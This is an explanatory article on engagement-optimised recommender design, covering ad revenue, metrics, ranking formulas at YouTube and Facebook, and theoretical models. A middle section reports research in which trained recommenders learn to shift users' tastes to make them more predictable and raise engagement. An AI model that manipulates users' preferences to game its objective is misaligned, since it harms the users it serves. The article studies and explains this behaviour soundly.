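# Engagement-optimised design and the attention economy: how metrics of attention shape what products ship

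## What engagement is and why companies optimise for it

The attention economy is the business of gathering people's attention and selling access to it, mostly to advertisers. Social networks, video services and search engines take part. Many of them practise engagement-optimised design, meaning they measure what users do, train software to increase it, and keep the features that raise those measurements. Critics blame the practice for compulsive use, angrier politics and harm to teenagers, while defenders answer that people come back to things they like.

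The idea that attention is scarce is older than the web. In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. The blog Conversable Economist (2015) carries long extracts. Simon thought most of the cost of information fell on the reader, and urged friends to include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them. He was thinking of managers with too many reports to read, and wanted systems that would take in more information than they put out. The same scarcity lets advertising-funded companies sell the attention they attract.

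### From minutes to money

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, charges nothing for an ordinary account. Its advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows (impressions) multiplied by the average price per ad. Impressions depend on how many people come, how long they stay and how many ads the company fits into each stretch of viewing (ad load). According to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), impressions rose 18% on the year before and the average price rose 6%. Together these make about 25%, which differs from the reported 24% rise in advertising revenue only because of rounding. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, attributed the extra impressions mainly to engagement and user growth, and to a lesser degree to changes in ad load.

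Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, nearly 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in September. Advertising revenue was therefore roughly $17 per daily user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day.

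Li told investors on the earlier call that revenue depends on two things, delivering engaging experiences and making money from that engagement. Li also said that ranking and product changes in the last quarter of 2025 raised views of ordinary Facebook posts and videos by 7%, and produced the largest quarterly revenue gain from Facebook product launches in two years. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Meta warns shareholders that falling engagement, "including time spent on our products", could reduce advertising revenue. It also lists as a risk that it may favour longer-term projects over near-term growth and engagement. The earnings call is better evidence than these warnings, which lawyers draft to cover as many risks as they can.

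Companies can earn more from the same amount of attention by targeting ads better. In the second half of 2025, Facebook earned nearly four times as much from moving ads to better-chosen users and moments as from raising its ad load. But good targeting needs data about behaviour. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report from a working group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes a loop in which time on the platform yields data, the data improve ad targeting, and better targeting gives companies more reason to keep people there longer. The report also identifies an incentive within companies, which reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

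Two of the institute's staff, Cooper and Arnao, add an argument about competition. A company that cannot raise its price to users has a strong incentive to raise what advertisers will pay, and a dominant network is unlikely to lose an unhappy user whose friends are all there. They argue that TikTok's late arrival and very fast growth do not contradict this, because TikTok won by predicting engagement better and its rivals then copied it. They reason from incentives and do not measure how much better feeds would be if competition were stronger. Subscription services also watch return visits closely because, as Stray and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, they have to keep their subscribers.

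### What companies count

Broadly, engagement is measured user behaviour. Stray and colleagues, several of whom work on large commercial systems, define it more carefully as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the company or someone else. The qualifier "think correlates" matters because every common measure leaves some doubt about whether the behaviour reflects that value.

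| Measure | What the company counts | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Openings of a link, post or video | Whether the headline delivered what it promised |
| Likes, comments, shares | Reactions to an item | Whether a reply was friendly or furious |
| Watch time, dwell time | How long a video plays or a post holds the screen | Whether the viewer was absorbed, slow or asleep |
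| Sessions | Separate visits | Whether the user meant to come or a notification prompted it |
| Daily active users | Different people who use the service on a given day | How long they stayed, and whether they were glad of it |
| Retention | Whether people keep coming back over weeks or months | Whether satisfaction or habit brings them |

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) divide this list in two. They use "engagement" for actions on a single item, such as a click or a minute of watching, and "retention" for a person's choice to use the platform at all, measured by sessions or active users. The paper is based on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms, so it reflects practice well, but much of what the participants reported rests on data that outsiders cannot see.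 One of its themes is that actions differ in value. A long comment, a bookmark or a decision to follow someone tends to predict future visits better than a quick tap.

### How a recommender chooses

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Most large systems work in broadly the same way once moderators and their tools have removed content that breaks the rules.

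1. **Gather candidates.** A fast, rough filter cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user.
2. **Predict actions.** Models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely the user is to click on each candidate, like it, comment on it or watch it to the end.
3. **Score.** The system combines the predictions into one number per item, typically by multiplying each by a ranking weight and adding up the results.
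4. **Order.** The highest scores go to the top. Many systems then reshuffle a little, for instance to avoid five posts in a row from the same source.

The scoring step carries most of the policy. Suppose a company looks at only two actions:

score = (weight on likes × chance of a like) + (weight on comments × chance of a comment)

A holiday photograph might have a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while a political jibe has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. With invented weights of 1 for likes and 10 for comments, the photograph scores 0.30 and the jibe 0.45, so the jibe ranks first. Cutting the comment weight to 3 changes the scores to 0.23 and 0.17, which puts the photograph first without anyone at the company expressing a view about photographs or politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that deployed formulas often contain hundreds of further terms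 and adjustments. Some of those terms are non-engagement signals, such as a rating of an item's quality or a prediction of how the user would answer a survey about it.

### Inside the software and inside the meeting

A ranking formula is one place where a metric can steer a product. A system's objective function is the quantity that engineers set it to maximise. In a feed, this is usually a weighted sum of predicted actions.

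Companies also use engagement metrics to decide what to ship. Before releasing a feature, a company usually runs an A/B test, giving random groups of users different versions and comparing what they do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these tests usually last one to two weeks and typically measure changes in clicks, impressions and quality scores. To be released, the feature has to meet a launch criterion, which is a rule about the measured results. Teams may also have longer-term goals, set for six to twelve months, which the company checks against a holdout group of users who never received the new features. The company as a whole may have headline targets such as daily active users or revenue.

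People who argue about whether a platform "maximises engagement" often mean different things by it. They may mean that its feed ranks posts by predicted clicks, or that the company ships only features that raise time spent. A company could do the second without using any click predictions in its feed. Launch criteria also affect parts of a product that no ranking model controls, such as the wording of a button or the number of steps it takes to close an account. Conversely, a feed may rank by predicted clicks while managers refuse any launch that lowers a safety score, a limit companies call a guardrail metric.

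Stray and colleagues describe a hypothetical news service that decides its readers should see a wider range of political views. Staff have to define diversity, pay people to rate sets of articles for it, train a model on the ratings, add the model to the ranking and run a test. If the test shows that diversity rose and engagement fell, colleagues with different goals negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss, because no formula settles it. If they keep the change, the team may set a guardrail so that a later launch does not undo it unnoticed. An earlier paper, *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), reduces the same process to three steps: people name an outcome, turn it into a metric and use the metric to adjust the recommendations. An aim that is never turned into a metric therefore has no obvious way to influence the product.

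### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. For example, a school test score is a fair guide to what a pupil has learned, as long as little depends on it. When promotion or funding depends on the score, teachers start to drill the test, and scores rise but become a worse guide to learning. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually summarised as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target".

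Engagement is a proxy for a feed's value to its users, as a test score is for learning. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) give examples of engagement that doesn't reflect value: a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. A system that optimises for replies will select posts that make people angry along with posts that start good conversations, because reply counts don't distinguish between them. Creators also adapt, asking followers for likes because they believe the algorithm rewards likes. Formal models are needed to study how far the gap between engagement and value widens under heavy optimisation.

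Even under Goodhart's law, some engagement measures serve a company better than others. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but by the company's account retention rose over the longer run.

### Preferences and priorities

Companies often defend engagement ranking by appealing to revealed preference, the idea in economics that what people do shows what they want. Cooper and Arnao counter with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host takes this as a request and refills it, and the guest, who had meant to eat less, empties it again. The guest's stated preference, which is what they would say if asked, may be the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceded a version of this in 2018, writing that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even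 when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Zuckerberg called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree, arguing that creators learn what to make from ranking systems.

A company's aims can also be inferred from its conduct. A revealed priority is what a company appears to value, judging by the metrics it rewards and the features it ships or refuses to ship. On the January 2026 earnings call, Zuckerberg spoke of feeds that would soon help people "improve their lives in the ways that they want". The results Li then listed were watch time on Instagram's short videos (up more than 30% in the United States), time spent on Threads (up 20% from that quarter's changes) and views on Facebook. Companies use earnings calls to present numbers that investors like, so one call is weak evidence of how the company makes decisions day to day.

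A heavy weight on engagement may reflect what a company can measure as much as what it wants. Behavioural data are many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers, and a team may rely on clicks because it has billions of them and little of anything better. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual items, but one reported that its predictions of users' answers correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

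### The claim and the defence

Critics of engagement-optimised design argue that the priorities a company measures determine how its product behaves more than its stated intentions do, and that this leads to harm. The argument has four steps, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Revenue favours an attention metric.** Earnings calls, securities filings and the arithmetic of advertising bear on this.
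2. **The metric becomes a target**, in the ranking formula, the launch criterion or both. Published formulas, internal documents and sworn testimony can show it.
3. **The target selects features and content.** The evidence here comes from companies' own A/B tests, from outside experiments that assign people to different feeds at random, and from audits of running systems.
4. **Users or society come to harm.** Researchers test this with deactivation studies, which pay people to stop using a service for a time, and with natural experiments and surveys. Courts and regulators have made findings of their own.

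The conclusion fails if any step in the argument fails. A company might optimise for watch time, fill its feeds with cooking videos and harm nobody. Teenagers might be harmed by messages from strangers, which a change in feed ranking would do little to stop. Comparing the metric with a company's stated intentions also requires cases where the two conflict, such as a feature that the company believes is good for its users but that lowers the metric. If companies regularly ship such features, the claim is doubtful.

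Defenders of optimising for engagement point out that nobody has to open an app. Meta tells its shareholders that it may lose users who do not find its products "useful, reliable, and trustworthy", and on this view a return visit is a sign that the user values the product. There is good evidence that engagement carries useful information. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less often. The difference lasted for months or years. The comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal feeds also used quality scores and other terms. Retention is also itself a behaviour, so the result cannot distinguish users who value the service from those who return out of habit.

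Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that adding quality ratings and item surveys can raise retention more than using predicted engagement alone. This supports the defence, because even a company that cares only about return visits has a selfish reason to show people better content, though only as long as better content brings them back.

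## Theory: what follows when a system maximises engagement

Whether better content brings people back depends on why they come and why they stay, which is seldom clear from behavioural data alone. Economists and computer scientists have therefore built simple mathematical models of users, feeds and creators to work out what happens when a system maximises engagement. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, but the models let researchers test the logic of the critics' argument, including whether a well-meaning company could still serve its users badly.

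### Two selves in one user

Someone who watches ten videos may have wanted ten, or may have wanted two and failed to stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this user as two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the current item and continues if it appeals. A deliberate self considers whether the visit as a whole is worthwhile, and in the model its judgement counts as the user's real interest. The company in the model has no advertisers and aims only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers their happiness from how much they use the product.

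If a user continues after each item with probability p, a session averages 1/(1 − p) items. On one feed, p is 0.5 and each item is worth 2 to the user after subtracting the value of the time it takes, so the user sees 2 items on average and gains 4. On another feed, p is 0.9 and each item is worth 0.05, so the user sees 10 items on average and gains 0.5. A system that maximises the number of items seen will select the second feed, even though it is worth an eighth as much to the user.

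In the full model, whether the user continues depends on two probabilities. Span, written q, is the chance after each item that the deliberate self still wants more. Moreishness, now written p, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item whatever the deliberate self would prefer. Each item is worth v on average while the deliberate self still wants more, and nothing afterwards. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

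A session then has two phases. While deliberate interest lasts, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected value is negative. With q at 0.5, v at 3 and W at 1, raising moreishness alone has these effects:

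| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Every step down this table looks like progress to the company until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that if the company can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises use always leaves the user with a value of zero.

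Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. If v in the same example is 3 + 2p instead of 3, the user gets the most value at p = 0.5, where it is 5, compared with 4 from a feed with no moreishness. Use keeps growing well past that point, to about 9.5 items per session at p ≈ 0.88, where the user's value has fallen to zero.

The feed that maximises use can differ from the one that maximises value for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold users' deliberate interest for longer with less valuable items, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Users can watch the whole series without any lapse of self-control. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users close to the best available result.

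The model assumes that the deliberate self foresees the whole visit and can refuse it, so nobody in the model is worse off on average for having the app. People who underestimate how long they will stay could be worse off, and experiments on self-control measure how common that is.

### A click counts once, however good the item

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a gap between engagement and value to users, even when users have perfect self-control. In the paper's model, a platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks the better one or neither. Most users mildly like popular items, while niche items delight a few and put off everyone else. The platform can learn who those few are only by showing a niche item as one of the two and observing what the user picks.

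Engagement in this model is whether the user chooses an item, and utility is how much the user values that choice. When niche fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by always showing two popular items, because looking for fans loses more clicks than it gains. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item, then drops the niche one if the user's choices suggest they don't want it. This policy relies only on clicks. It lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53% if the platform gives each period 99% of the weight of the one before.

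The mixture's effect on engagement depends heavily on how patient the platform is. A platform that values only the current interaction would lose 10.6% of its engagement by showing the mixture, for a 29% gain in utility. Exploring loses engagement early and brings its benefit later, so a company that judged the mixed feed by a one- or two-week A/B test might see mainly the loss.

The 53% follows almost directly from a single assumption, that fans enjoy niche items more the rarer the fans are. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them, while a popular item is worth 1 to any user. Serving those fans adds about 1 to the average user's utility per period. The all-popular feed provides about 1.86, so the gain is close to 54% however few fans there are. Engagement hardly changes, because a click counts the same however much the user enjoys the item. Besbes and colleagues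 also ran simulations with other distributions of taste and with a platform that knew less at the outset. They again found large losses of utility from the all-popular feed in many settings, but the size varied.

### Creators who compete for the ranking

Ranking also affects what content creators produce. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who each choose how much to invest in quality, which users like, and in gaming tricks such as clickbait headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks require less investment for the same gain. Creators compete for users, and the platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would still accept. The paper analyses Nash equilibria, in which no creator can gain by changing only their own strategy.

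In the simplest case, tricks take no effort and all users are alike. Creators competing for engagement add tricks until an item is barely worth the user's time. Better quality makes room for more tricks, so the best-made items also carry the most clickbait, and users get no net value from any of them. If the platform instead picked at random among acceptable items, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or add tricks, and users would keep whatever value effortless content has. Engagement ranking therefore leaves these users worse off than random recommendations if effortless content has any value to them, and no better off if it has none.

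When tricks take more effort, the average quality of what users consume falls, because creators still need tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. When tricks take no effort, users consume as much quality as they would under an ideal ranking by quality, although the tricks cancel out the benefit. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, since creators would waste less effort figuring out how to game them. This advice depends heavily on users being alike. If users fall into many groups that differ sharply in how much clickbait they tolerate, the quality they consume under engagement ranking can approach zero even when tricks take no effort.

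The same difference between users affects how well engagement ranking does, both at producing engagement and at serving users' welfare. If users are alike, it produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. If they fall into many distinct groups, each creator targets one group, has little to gain and so invests little, and ranking by quality can then produce more engagement. For users' welfare, engagement ranking can beat random recommendations when there are two groups with fairly similar tolerance, because an item that the less tolerant group will accept gives the more tolerant group a net benefit. If the two groups differ more in tolerance, random recommendations can be better for users.

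Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds. They used an angry tone as the measure of tricks and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Likes are a form of engagement, so they are poor evidence of quality, and a snapshot of tweets cannot show how creators respond when a metric changes.

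### Systems that change what users want

A system that engineers judge by how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning people's tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads software to change its users. An incentive to change them may exist without having any effect. For example, a program that trains only on the next click is not rewarded for how its choices affect next month's clicks.

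Adding an outer training loop exposed that incentive without changing the goal. The loop trained many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to make their own future inputs easier to predict scored well and were copied. In small test problems designed to detect this shortcut, ordinary training almost never produced it, but training with the outer loop and many copies often did.

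Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service where showing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and where readers who disliked the top story came back less often. The outer loop made predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so the result concerns only how much the training method added. Moving the copies between different simulated audiences removed most of the problem in the small tests but failed in the news service.

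A company that keeps whichever version of its feed did best in the last A/B test is also running an outer loop of selection, which includes its managers. Krueger and colleagues did not model A/B tests, but the same kind of selection could favour versions that change users, even if every ranking model in the feed optimises only for the next click.

Engineers train some recommenders by reinforcement learning, which adjusts software to maximise its total reward over many steps. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared such a system with one that optimised only the next choice. Their simulated users started with similar tastes and gradually adopted tastes that the feed served well. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a system could gain engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. Both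 systems did this, but the one trained by reinforcement learning did it far more.

The researchers valued the items users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed on a random feed. The units are arbitrary.

| System | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
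| Looks ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary engagement metrics correspond to the first column of scores, where the system that looks ahead easily scores highest. Judged by the tastes those users started with, the same system scored slightly below zero. The results do not settle which tastes should count, since people also come to like things for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues treat the two alternative measures as warning signs and do not claim that people's tastes should stay the same.

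The penalty reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised system, a loss they describe as slight. A launch criterion based on engagement would reject the penalised version. They also chose a setting where manipulation increases engagement, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens on real platforms.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024, three of them at Meta) shows that the link between clicks and harm depends heavily on whether users' tastes change. In its model, the platform never recommends anything harmful, but a user who finds nothing to click looks elsewhere and may land on something harmful. If tastes are fixed, the feed that attracts the most clicks also does the least harm. For example, if harmful items make up a tenth of the total appeal of everything available,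 raising the chance of a click from 60% to 80% halves the chance of harm, from 4% to 2%.

This theoretical defence of maximising clicks fails once people's tastes move towards what they consume. A harmless recommendation can then draw someone closer to harmful material that the platform would never show. Chee and colleagues tested rankings that accounted for this drift in a simulation based on real film ratings, where parental guidance labels determined which films counted as harmful. On the combined goal of more clicks and less harm, these rankings did up to 77% better than the alternatives.

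### What the objective leaves out

Each model above describes a particular way engagement can diverge from value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about objectives that omit some of what people value. If everything people value draws on the same limited resources and optimisation eventually converges, everything missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level.

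When a system has settled on the highest score it can reach, anything its objective leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could cut it further, use the freed resources for something the objective rewards, and score higher. In a feed scored only on watch time and comments, accuracy would therefore fall as low as it can go, as long as accurate posts compete with more watchable ones for the same slots. The conclusion is weaker where accuracy itself keeps people watching, because the trade-off is weaker.

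How much people lose depends on how far things they value can fall when the objective leaves them out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation is sure to harm people eventually if one of these things can fall far enough. Laws, content moderation and guardrail metrics limit how far some of them can fall, which is a theoretical argument for having such limits. The theorem describes the end point of optimisation, but engineers change ranking formulas often and may never get near that point.

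The problem is older than recommender systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates it to the principal–agent problem in economics, where one party designs incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe. A government that funds schools by their test scores faces much the same problem.

### When engagement and welfare rise together

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a platform that infers each person's tastes partly from other people's behaviour. With limited data, the platform learns what the majority likes and recommends that to everyone. If enough majority users organise to deliberately interact with a niche item, the platform can learn the minority's tastes too, and some people get better recommendations while nobody gets worse ones.

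Engagement rises as well, partly because the platform counts the campaign's clicks, which people made out of solidarity, as if they had enjoyed the item. Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using data from Goodreads, a site where readers log and rate books. Recommendations for niche readers improved with little loss of overall accuracy, but the simulated campaign enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books. People do make smaller efforts of this kind. Of 100 users the researchers surveyed, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

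Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could test whether its engagement is valuable by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In their model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if moreishness exceeds span, and eventually rises if span exceeds moreishness. Counting users also helps, because longer sessions among fewer users point to moreish content. Another test is to add a reminder to take a break, because people who are still interested will carry on, while those who were merely hooked will tend to leave. Autoplay has the opposite effect, since it gives the deliberate self fewer chances to stop.

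No model can show how large a real harm is without measurements of this kind. Several of the results above show that a bad outcome is possible under some settings, but not whether any actual platform has those settings. In the first example from Kleinberg and colleagues' full model, with no moreishness, sessions average 2 items and are worth 4 to the user. The average could rise to 3 items because span rose from a half to two-thirds, which would make a session worth 6, or because moreishness rose from zero to a half, which would make it worth 3. A dashboard of average session length would show the same 50% increase in both cases.

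## Ranking formulas: what deployed recommenders are told to predict

Theorists can pick convenient numbers for a model feed, but engineers at a real company have to settle on actual ones. Some of those numbers are public. YouTube's engineers have described their ranking systems in papers, X has published much of its code, and leaks have exposed formulas from Facebook and TikTok. Most of them are versions of one equation:

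score = sum over actions of (ranking weight × predicted probability of the action)

People choose the weights. For something continuous, such as viewing time, a model predicts an expected number of seconds in place of a probability.

Take again the holiday photograph, with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and the political jibe, with 5% and 4%. If likes and comments count equally, the photograph wins by 0.21 to 0.09. If a comment counts 15 times as much as a like, the jibe wins:

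photograph: (1 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.35

jibe: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65

The photograph is 15 percentage points ahead on likes and 3 behind on comments, so it ranks lower once a comment is worth more than five likes. At both Facebook and X, the reported weight on a full comment or reply has been at least ten times that on a like.

### YouTube: clicks, minutes and stars

Before 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to drive views, which began with a click. Uploaders attracted clicks with misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps opening videos of people in their bedrooms talking about it, each of which counted as a successful suggestion.

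YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) announced that the company would now favour videos that increased the time people spent watching, including the time they spent on whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss. It later extended the change to YouTube search. YouTube was still targeting engagement, now measured by watch time instead of views, and it told creators that longer viewing would create more chances to earn revenue. It also wanted to compete with television. People watched 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day.

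*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) explains how engineers built watch time into a ranking model. They started from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event such as a click. Logistic regression normally counts every example once. The engineers instead weighted each clicked video by how long the user watched it, and counted each ignored video once.

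Suppose YouTube shows a certain kind of video N times, and k people click and watch for T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₖ seconds. The model outputs a number s between 0 and 1, and training picks the s that maximises

(T₁ + … + Tₖ) × log s + (N − k) × log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds at the best fit:

s / (1 − s) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the right-hand side by N gives E / (1 − P), where E is the average watch time per showing, counting ignored videos as zero, and P is the share of showings that led to a click. P is usually small, so the odds are close to E. In logistic regression, the odds equal the exponential of the model's raw output, so YouTube could compute that exponential when serving videos and rank them by roughly how many seconds of watch time each would add.

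With invented figures for two videos, each shown 1,000 times, the change looks like this:

| | Real highlights | Misleading title |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 80 |
| Average watch after a click | 300 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Watch time per showing (E) | 6.0 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| What the model learns, E / (1 − P) | 6.1 | 1.7 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first by four to one, while ranking by watch time reverses the order. The approximation overstates watch time more for videos that people click more often. At a click rate of 8% the estimate is about 9% too high, and at 50% it would be twice the true value.

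Watch time is harder to fake than clicks, but it reveals little about whether viewers were glad they watched. In YouTube's own account, the writer acknowledges this, recalling late nights spent on random videos when a language lesson or a cooking tutorial would have been a better use of the time. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was looking for a measure of "quality watch time" and had not decided how it would work. A poor choice would have affected much more than the ranking model, because YouTube used such metrics as goals for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay.

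By then, its engineers were already predicting more than watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and users' ratings of recommendations. One neural network makes all the predictions, but each prediction can draw on different parts of it, because making loosely related tasks share the same parts can make the predictions worse.

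The same system is designed to correct for its own influence on the data. People click on a video partly because it appears at the top, so a model trained on those clicks without correction will keep promoting whatever the previous model promoted. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a small side network that estimates how much of a click was due to position, leaving the main network to learn what the viewer wanted.

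The engineers combine the predictions by "weighted multiplication", which usually means raising each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. This gives the same order as a weighted sum of the predictions' logarithms. A near-zero prediction on one objective can put a video low in the ranking even if it does well on the others. The engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction. The paper doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell how many minutes of viewing YouTube would give up for a satisfied viewer.

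YouTube uses surveys to measure what it calls "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watch time only if they give four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube tests the model on survey answers kept out of the training data.

Star ratings have a weakness too, since a viewer may love a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube also has human evaluators assess whether a video is authoritative or "borderline", meaning close to breaking the rules, and a model extends their assessments to the whole site. YouTube then promotes authoritative videos and demotes borderline ones. It denies that this works against its own metric, because it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a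 half months when it demoted tabloid-style content.

According to OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026), YouTube said in September 2026 that it considers click-through rate, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and viewer surveys together when ranking videos, and weighs them differently for each person and device.

### Facebook: points for conversation

While YouTube was refining its measures of viewing, Facebook decided that its users were viewing too much. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that it would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family, over public posts and videos. Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve users' well-being, and expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*,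 found another reason in internal documents, which showed that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017.

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) describes an internal note from December 2017 that set out the metric's values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
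| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for RSVPs, which they put at 30. The company could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. An insult of five different words from a stranger could therefore score 9 points, the same as nine likes before that multiplication.

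Facebook built this scale in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that they cared more about who was interacting with them than about how. It also analysed experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts the people who received them would write. Comments were therefore valued highly partly because they got people to post again, and Facebook was short of new posts. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research group, pointed out to Metz that the note does not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

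Scores also depended on people other than the viewer. A component called "downstream MSI" raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A user who did not want to join an argument might still see the post that started it, because the system predicted that friends of friends would join in. Facebook reduced the role of this component for civic and health posts in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it lowered engagement. Jonathan Stray, who researches recommender systems, told Hendrix in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that two other platforms had privately reported making similar changes.

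Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric addressed a real flaw in watch time, which doesn't measure whether a post brings people together. But MSI counted replies and barely distinguished friendly ones from hostile ones. Publishers and political parties soon told Facebook that attacks did well under the new rules.

A formula that rewards active responses also gives more influence to the people who respond most. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a news list in which each click on an article adds 1 to its popularity. In the most extreme setting, a click followed by a "highlight", which stands for a like or share, adds 101. The study's participants with more extreme views highlighted more often. If, say, 10% of extreme readers' clicks and 5% of moderate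 readers' clicks led to a highlight, an average click would add 11 if it came from an extreme reader and 6 if it came from a moderate one. The articles that extreme readers prefer then rise, and moderate readers see and click on them more.

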